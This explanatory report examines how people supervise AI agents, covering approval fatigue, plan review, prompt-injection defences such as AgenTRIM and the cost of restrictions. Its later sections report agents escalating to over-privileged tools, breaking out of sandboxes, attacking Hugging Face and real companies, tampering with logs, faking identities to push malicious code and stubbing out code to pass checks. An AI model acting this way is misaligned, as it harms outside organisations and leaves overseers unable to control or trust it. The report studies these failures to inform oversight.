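Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

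In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), university researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

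Researchers described this problem long before language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person becomes its supervisor and loses the practice they would need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less when it is reliable. Salerno and colleagues cite research on browser warnings that found people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

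People are strongly tempted to approve requests without reading them carefully when almost all are harmless. Suppose a programmer answers 100 requests a day and reads each for ten seconds, which takes about 17 minutes. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, she will see one every 100 working days or so, after about 28 hours of reading harmless ones. A better agent would make dangerous requests even rarer, and she would be even less ready for one.

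### Looking without seeing the error

Reading a request carefully may not be enough. The office manager can read every word of a request to pay a supplier £4,200 and still not know whether the firm owes the money, unless she redoes the checking she delegated.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people judge work they have handed to an agent. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks exposed, and in two it had an error that the checks missed. The researchers had warned the participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

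The participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking a supervisor "are you sure?" would therefore have caught few of these mistakes. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code.

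Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of the hidden errors. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who delegates to agents every day may be no better at catching their errors.

Seeing the agent fail appears to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

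### A permission that lasts

A user who tires of approval requests can approve them all in advance, as Matt Robb did when he chose "Always" for Meta's agent Muse. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that within a day of starting on his Facebook Marketplace listing, Muse had agreed a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb had expected Muse to consult him first and didn't know about any of this.

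According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel, the software that controls Muse, prompts the user only if no existing permission covers the action. Robb had answered a general question before there was a buyer, a price or a pickup time. His answer covered decisions he would probably have wanted to make himself, so Sentinel did not prompt him again.

Robb's choice did not cause every problem. On another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. A standing permission removes the approval step at which a user might notice such a mistake. Axios reports that Muse users can instead limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. If Robb had understood that he needed to, he could have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard and made the final agreement himself.

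Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect only fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each one, relying on a model's review, or writing their own rules in advance about consequences. The rules blocked less overreach than either other method. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions, and when asked, they explicitly approved most of the oversteps.

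### Fewer and weightier questions

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks mainly about sensitive ones. The number of questions then depends on what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible.

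At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval for about eight. A person could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes, whereas spending ten seconds on every action would take nearly three hours. But a Claude model made the estimate from each call and the conversation around it, and could not follow whole sessions. Stricter definitions also produce many more approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi labelled more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible.

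Asking fewer questions also won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers, even when fresh, missed most of the dangerous commands. Important requests have to look different from routine ones and contain what the person needs to judge them. A payment request, for example, would include the invoice, the matching order, any recent change of bank details, and whether the firm could get the money back. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so clear labels might help people give these requests the attention they already intend to.

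Users also need more options than yes and no. If the assistant asks to use the director's login and the manager refuses, it may look for another way around the payment limit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. The manager could then rule out any attempt to bypass the director's approval, and the assistant would have to stop or ask her what to do.

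### Approving the plan

People examine plans more critically than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Reviewing plans also suits what people know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message sets off about ten agent actions on average, so one decision about a plan can replace many small ones.

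The 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or solves the wrong problem, and Anthropic's experiment hid dangerous text only in single commands, not in plans. An agent can also make mistakes in carrying out a good plan. The office manager would approve "pay every invoice that matches an order", but the assistant could still pay the wrong supplier because two have similar names. The plan also wouldn't mention the director's login, since the assistant discovers the payment limit only on reaching it.

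Plan approval therefore protects most when software holds the agent to the plan, as some of the planned designs do, or makes it ask for approval again before departing from it. Salerno and colleagues summarise a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end. In the invoice example, the assistant could match all the invoices, then stop and show the manager the nine payees and amounts together.

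### Stepping in while the agent works

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to let it run and interrupt when they want a change. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that everyone became more trusting over time.

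The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The sceptical reading seems better supported, because even experienced users leave about 91% of turns alone, and their interruptions are often for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Harder tasks may also need more input. The figures don't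 measure how many harmful actions people stopped, or how many they saw too late.

Interruption works only if someone is watching and there is time to act. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. At PocketOS, even a programmer watching the screen would have had little chance to stop the deletion, which took nine seconds.

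The agent can also stop to ask the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on interfaces designed to manipulate users. OpenAI's Operator avoided the traps most often and sometimes asked the user for confirmation in sensitive situations. People should find such questions easier to take seriously, because they tend to come when there is something to decide. But they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so an assistant won't ask if it is confident about the wrong supplier, and it has no reason to ask if a planted email has hijacked it.

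### Reviewing the work afterwards

Salerno and colleagues found that 52.3% of the practitioners they surveyed check the result once the agent has finished. This lets the agent work without interruptions and gives the reviewer the whole result to judge. It works for mistakes the reviewer can still correct, such as errors in unreleased code or invoices filed in the wrong folder. It comes too late if the agent has already paid a fraudster or given a stranger someone's address.

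The Python tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study show how much such a review can miss. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, so the most useful addition is often an automatic check that exposes hidden errors. For the invoice assistant, ordinary software could compare the day's payments with the orders and the supplier register, and show the manager only the mismatches. She would have to remember that finding no mismatches rules out only the errors this comparison can detect. Participants in the study had heard a similar warning and still missed most of the hidden errors.

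### When careful approval is worth the time

Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, but still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because the testers were answering a stream of prompts while trying to finish another task. An engineer who sets aside half an hour to review a database change has only one decision to make and can look things up first.

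The approver may also have information that no automated check receives. A classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands has no way to take into account that a customer is relying on the old database until Friday, or that a supplier phoned to say its bank details had not changed. If the manager can't judge a payment from the prompt alone, she needs the documents and time to review them. That is practical for nine payments a month but not for hundreds of shell commands a day. The approver also needs the right skills, since even the advanced programmers in the Python tasks missed more than 40% of the hidden errors.

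A firm that relies on people to approve an agent's actions can test how carefully they check, as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a real request with one that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved. If the approvers refuse only two in ten of these requests, the firm needs another safeguard. Such tests are probably better for measuring attention than for raising it. In the Python tasks, people took extra care after a visible failure, but that care seemed to disappear after one task that the agent got entirely right.

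## How much usefulness restrictions cost

Checking nine payments takes the office manager about an hour a month. Other restrictions take no one's time but leave work undone, as when an assistant refuses to pay a genuine invoice because the supplier is new. A firm deciding whether to adopt a restriction needs to know how much harm it would prevent and how much work would be lost.

### Measuring both sides

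Researchers who test defences against prompt injection usually report the agent's task success without attack, its task success under attack, and the attack success rate. Task success is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and an attack means that someone has planted malicious instructions.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero. An assistant that stops processing the month's invoices whenever it finds a suspicious email leaks nothing, but anyone who can email it can stop the firm from paying its suppliers. Only task success under attack reveals that problem. For overeager actions, researchers can replace the attack success rate with the share of runs in which the agent oversteps.

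One restriction is better than another outright if it does at least as well on all three figures and better on at least one. Here are three invented agents:

| Invented agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Filtered | 75% | 70% | 5% |
| Locked | 50% | 48% | 5% |

If we plot attack success on the horizontal axis and task success without attack on the vertical axis, the best position is the top left corner. Filtered is near the left edge, directly above Locked, so it is strictly better than Locked: it is just as safe and finishes more work. Loose is slightly higher than Filtered but far to the right, so the choice between those two depends on how much a failed task matters compared with a successful attack.

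Suppose a failed task costs the firm £10 of someone's time, and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, Filtered fails about 50 more than Loose, which costs £500, but it cuts the chance that the one attack succeeds by 25 percentage points. Filtered is the better choice if a successful attack would cost more than about £2,000 (£500/0.25). That makes it the better choice for an assistant that can make a £4,200 payment, but probably not for one that only sorts press cuttings.

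The calculation depends on an assumed attack rate, because benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed, not how often they happen. If only one task in 10,000 contained an attack, the threshold would be £20,000. The firm must also decide how much weight to give to harm to other people, such as a supplier whose contract leaks.

### Hiding dangerous tools until a step needs them

According to Betser, Bose and colleagues in *AgenTRIM* (January 2026), many defences reduce attacks by restricting tools more than necessary, and the agent then fails at legitimate work. Their own system, developed at the technology company Fujitsu, tries to withhold only the tools the current step doesn't need.

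Before anyone uses the agent, the software reads the agent's code to list its tools, runs each one to confirm what it does, and writes a new description based on the result. By default, it then labels a tool high-risk if it makes a lasting change, such as sending money, and low-risk if it only reads data.

While the agent works, the software checks which tools the agent proposes to use at each step. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed. If it proposes a mixture, it gets the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step. A separate model judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress. Like auto mode's classifier, this model doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. But the summary draws on the results of earlier tool calls, so planted text could influence the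 model indirectly.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and compared it with four simpler defences that come with the benchmark. These are averages over five runs:

| Defence | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Choose the tools at the start | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| Scan tool results for attacks | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
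| Mark tool results as data | 69.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Repeat the user's request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

On these figures, AgenTRIM does better on both task success and security than no defence and three of the four alternatives. The fourth, repeating the user's request, completes slightly more tasks, a difference that could easily be chance, but lets through about five times as many attacks. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, AgenTRIM is the better of these two when a successful attack does more harm than about 150 failed tasks. The table leaves out that AgenTRIM takes about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and costs about twice as much to run.

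The results only partly support the claim about over-restriction. Choosing the tools at the start reduced task success by about eight points, but the largest loss, about 30 points, came from scanning tool results for attacks, which doesn't restrict tools. Betser and colleagues also report that AgenTRIM beats more elaborate systems such as CaMeL, but they took those systems' results from other papers. Attack success without a defence ranged from 17% to 51% in those papers, so the tests can't have been equivalent.

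AgenTRIM raised task success even without attacks, though the restriction probably wasn't the reason. The undefended agent often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly. In one banking task, it kept requesting longer lists of past transactions when it needed the list of scheduled payments. AgenTRIM's progress summary helps the agent move on, and task success dropped significantly when the researchers removed it. But with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, AgenTRIM reduced task success without attacks from 67.4% to 66.0%.

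When the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and when they labelled every tool low-risk, attacks succeeded much more often. Most of the attacks that still worked under the default labels told the agent to visit a web page, which counts as reading. But visiting a page can also send data out, so a firm with secrets might have to label browsing high-risk and accept some loss of usefulness. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better by themselves, so AgenTRIM would have less to prevent for the same running cost.

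### Fewer tools with the same power

A coding agent usually has a shell and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. In a July 2026 experiment, Yang, Yu and Desell replaced all of these with a single tool that runs Python and shell commands (*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, 2026). They compared this setup with the default tools and with a version that had a shell and reading tools but no editing tools.

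Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two versions.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in tasks passed (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computing | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (could be chance) |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (could be chance) |
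| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

The differences in tasks passed could all be due to chance. Codex saved money on repairs by combining several searches in one script and printing less of what it found. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, so it produced about 40% more text. Much of its extra cost came from long, failed attempts. On repairs it succeeded at with all three sets of tools, using the single tool cost only 4.1% more, which could also be due to chance.

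Restricting the agent to a single tool reduced its usefulness only slightly because it took away no abilities. The tool can do anything a shell can, and Yang and colleagues had switched off the permission prompts and the sandbox. The agent could delete a database as easily as one with ten tools. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how restricted an agent is, and the result doesn't show that limiting an agent's power has little effect on its usefulness. A single tool does give a safety check only one kind of call to inspect, but each call may contain a whole script, which is harder to judge than a request to read one file.

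The effect of changing an agent's tools also varies widely between agents. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared several agents on one software task, using either command-line tools alone or additional tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. With the connected tools, Codex processed 16 times as much text, while Claude Code processed 43% less. Each comparison rests on only five or six completed runs, but a firm would be unwise to assume a saving reported for one agent will carry over to another.

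### Tools the model could do without

Giving a model a tool can make its answers worse. In *Are Tools All We Need?* (May 2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave three models school arithmetic problems with added distractors, sentences that sounded relevant but didn't help. Access to a calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 90.7% to 76.6% and that of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, from 85.4% to 52.1%. On questions that needed facts from several passages, search and reading tools lowered the scores by at most 2.5 points.

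To find out why, the researchers added the parts of tool use one at a time. They made the model write in the format for calling tools, then gave it a calculator that returned nothing useful, and finally gave it a working one. For GPT-4.1-mini on the arithmetic problems, the changes in points were

−4.0 (format) − 37.9 (calling a tool) + 27.8 (useful results) = −14.1

The middle figure probably overstates the harm from calling tools, because a broken calculator can confuse a model in ways a working one doesn't. That would overstate the gain from useful results by the same amount, so the total is unaffected. The calculator also added little to what the model could already do. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini could solve 95% of the problems it solved with the working calculator but not the broken one.

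The paper's results suggest that distractors in the input don't cause this loss, although the paper presents it as a problem that arises when they are present. GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points on problems labelled "base", apparently the versions without distractors, and an average of 13.2 on the versions with them. The better explanation is that these fairly small models reasoned less well when they had to work through tool calls. Leading models may lose much less.

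Restrictions reduce usefulness only slightly when they remove something the agent doesn't need, such as a payment tool while it is only reading email, or an editing tool when it also has a shell. They reduce it most when the job requires the dangerous action, or when the agent has to act on what a stranger wrote. CaMeL restricts that second kind of work, which helps explain why it completed only about 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks in its competitors' tests.

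### What greater autonomy is worth

Benchmarks count completed tasks, but a firm wants to know how much more useful work a less restricted agent would do. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) among business users of auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and users weren't randomly assigned to auto mode. Early adopters may already have been submitting more changes than their colleagues.

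The time people save by not reading prompts can't explain much of the increase, because a programmer who spends 17 minutes a day on prompts would save only about 3.5% of an eight-hour day. If auto mode caused most of the 25% increase, the main reason must be that agents keep working when nobody is there to answer prompts. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready to review by morning.

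More code is also worth less than it seems. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public records and Microsoft's internal data to study more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
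|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. The unattended agents raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, an increase of about 17%. This is the study's closest measure of the value of extra autonomy.

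Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases by the work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output Y would depend on AI-written code X and human effort H as follows:

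Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work start in equal amounts, doubling the code would raise output by about 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more work.

If this is right, how much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on whose time it takes. A check that doubles an agent's working time may make almost no difference to a firm if the finished code would have waited a day for review anyway. An approval prompt takes reviewers' time, which is what limits output. This is a better argument for automated checks than the 25% figure, and it also favours sandboxes and narrow permissions, which take little of people's time once they are set up.

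The study isn't a randomised experiment either, although the researchers found no sign that the two groups' trends already differed before adoption. They also couldn't measure software quality directly, and they left out programs that firms build for their own use. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, though those tools are now old.

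### Eleven days of supervised autonomy

The value of autonomy is much easier to see in some projects. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He estimated that a small team would need a year, during which it couldn't fix bugs or add features. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of Claude, up to 64 at a time, did it in 11 days in May 2026.

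Nobody could have approved each step, because the agents made 6,502 commits in 11 days, including about one every five seconds in the busiest hour. Spending a minute on each would have taken Sumner nearly ten hours a day.

Sumner supervised the process instead. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. At least two other agents checked each agent's code for faults, seeing the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he changed their instructions to keep it from happening again.

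Several of those changes were restrictions. About two minutes into the full run, agents began interfering with one another's work by using commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands and the work resumed. Later, the agents made code compile by replacing the difficult parts with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long justification. When some tests used up the computer's resources, Sumner wrote that this called for "stronger isolation than 'please'", and he used the operating system to limit each process's memory and computing time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

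In this project, restrictions made the agents more useful by stopping them from destroying one another's work. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code contained an unreleased version of Bun.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he chose to write about a project that succeeded. The conditions were also unusually good, because the agents had a working program to copy and a huge set of tests, and Sumner could throw the new version away if it failed. The invoice assistant has no such tests, and the firm can't undo a payment.

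### Why a cautious firm can lose out

When a firm restricts its agents, it bears all of the loss from slower or unfinished work but shares the benefit with others. The firm already has a good reason to stop an agent from deleting company files, because it would suffer the harm itself. But when an agent leaks a supplier's contract or breaks into another company's systems, much of the harm falls on outsiders. Competition therefore most strongly discourages the restrictions that protect outsiders.

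Suppose ten firms use similar agents (all the numbers here are invented). Each firm that uses a restriction loses £40,000 of work a year and prevents £60,000 of expected harm, of which £15,000 would have fallen on the firm itself and £5,000 on each of the other nine. The table shows how much better or worse off one firm is than if no firm used the restriction.

| | The other nine don't restrict | The other nine restrict |
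|---|---|---|
| This firm doesn't restrict | £0 | +£45,000 |
| This firm restricts | −£25,000 | +£20,000 |

Each firm is £25,000 better off without the restriction, whatever the others do. But if none of the ten restricts its agents, each is £20,000 worse off than if all of them did. The pressure to avoid restrictions is stronger if customers move to whichever firm works fastest.

Developers face a similar problem, because users who find an agent's checks annoying can turn them off or switch to another product. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with a standing rule to allow some shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode is partly a response to users like these.

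Cheaper restrictions would weaken the pressure. If the restriction in the example cost less than £15,000, each firm would adopt it out of self-interest. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in August 2026, when it stopped charging Claude Code users on most plans for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes. Methods like AgenTRIM could do more if their results hold up with newer models and in real work.

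Firms would also restrict their agents more if they had to pay for more of the harm the agents cause. In the example, the firm would adopt the restriction once it bore more than £40,000 of the £60,000. A contract could make a firm compensate its suppliers for leaks, and an insurer could charge more to cover an agent with broad permissions.

Competition can favour caution if buyers can compare products. Anthropic advertised auto mode partly by publishing test results in which attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's product, which gives OpenAI a reason to improve. But Anthropic, which paid for the test, didn't publish how many legitimate tasks each product completed. An independent tester would need to report both measures, or a developer could win the comparison with an agent that refuses too much.

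Better evidence might also reduce the fear of falling behind. The 180% rise in coding activity from AI is measured against not using AI tools. It doesn't show how tightly the firms restricted their agents, though a manager who hears this figure may think she has to avoid all restrictions. Releases rose by only 30%, and a restricted agent could presumably achieve much of that increase.

An agreement that bound all ten firms would remove the disadvantage of acting alone, since each would know that the others were accepting the same losses. It would be less effective if it left out a major competitor, which could keep working faster and benefit from the others' caution.

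## Whether restrictions hold as agents become more capable

An agreement among ten firms to restrict their agents would achieve little if next year's agents could get round the restrictions. More capable agents may understand more clearly what their users have authorised, but they are also better at finding ways past obstacles and can keep trying for longer.

### Choosing more power than a task needs

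An agent can stay within its permissions and still take an unnecessary risk by using a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, health care and business. In each task, the agent has six tools that can each do the job, but three give it more power than it needs, for instance by letting it act as an administrator or skip an approval step. The researchers made the weaker tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

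If p is a tool's level of privilege, choosing tool h counts as over-privileged when the agent has not yet tried some sufficient tool ℓ with

p(ℓ) < p(h)

Six of the 11 models did this at least once in more than 30% of tasks. The small models Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B did so in 64.9% and 55.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times as large as Qwen3-8B, did so in about a third of tasks.

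GPT-5.2 chose more powerful tools much more often after weaker ones failed. It began with a more powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after a single weaker tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The measure is strict, since a person who had seen two of three tools fail might also skip the third. But connections drop every day, and an agent that responds by using an administrator's login will often be using it when something else goes wrong.

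Ordinary safety training did little to stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needed. One method cut a small Qwen model's AgentHarm score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse criminal requests apparently teaches it little about which tools to use for legitimate ones.

The researchers therefore trained models to prefer weaker tools. They first showed the models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with weak tools and penalised them for escalating early to stronger ones. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of overreach from 64.9% to 27.02%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. Written instructions to use the least privilege helped less, and their effect faded after failures. Even after training, Qwen3-8B overreached far more often than the best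 commercial models did without it. The researchers tried the method only on small models in simulation.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, whereas ToolPrivBench's agents chose among tools that the researchers had provided. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

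The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. They could reach one shared service for installing software. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and left its product classifiers off to measure the models' full ability. It also wasn't running the monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its other projects.

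The agents used previously unknown flaws in the shared service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. By 19 July they also had full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

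None of this helped the agents. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Like the agents in ToolPrivBench, these agents sought more power when the permitted approach failed.

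Some agents refused to join the attack. Another stopped because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then continued when a fellow agent posted approval. An approval system can therefore fail if an agent accepts approval from anyone who can message it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. In late May, one internal team noticed that agents were using the internet, which was forbidden, and sending each other messages. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, so OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter access controls. The agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging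 Face had publicly reported the intrusion.

OpenAI then locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs and commissioned an outside investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote that they found about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board, and that some had tried to tamper with logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigation therefore excluded the weeks in which the habit developed and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network, for which the public has only OpenAI's account.

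### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations while trying to break into fictional ones. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its product safeguards for the tests, but the models kept their safety training.

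Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used a login from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

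Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, and told Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which it had missed for about seven months.

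In July, Anthropic thought the breaches were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That September, after a longer study, it withdrew much of that judgement in an alignment assessment. The earlier judgement had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the researchers reran it from points in the record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

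Anthropic now describes two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The reruns also weakened the most reassuring result from July, that an internal model had stopped by itself. When the researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack.

OpenAI's models made a similar mistake in a test run by Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of them broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name, again because of an unintended open connection. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected. Because two developers' models failed in the same way in Irregular's tests, the test environment is at least part of the explanation.

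### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

In the British case, the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to break into simulated company networks. AISI also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

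Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, overstepping in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because agents left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, so the true gap between the models could be much smaller.

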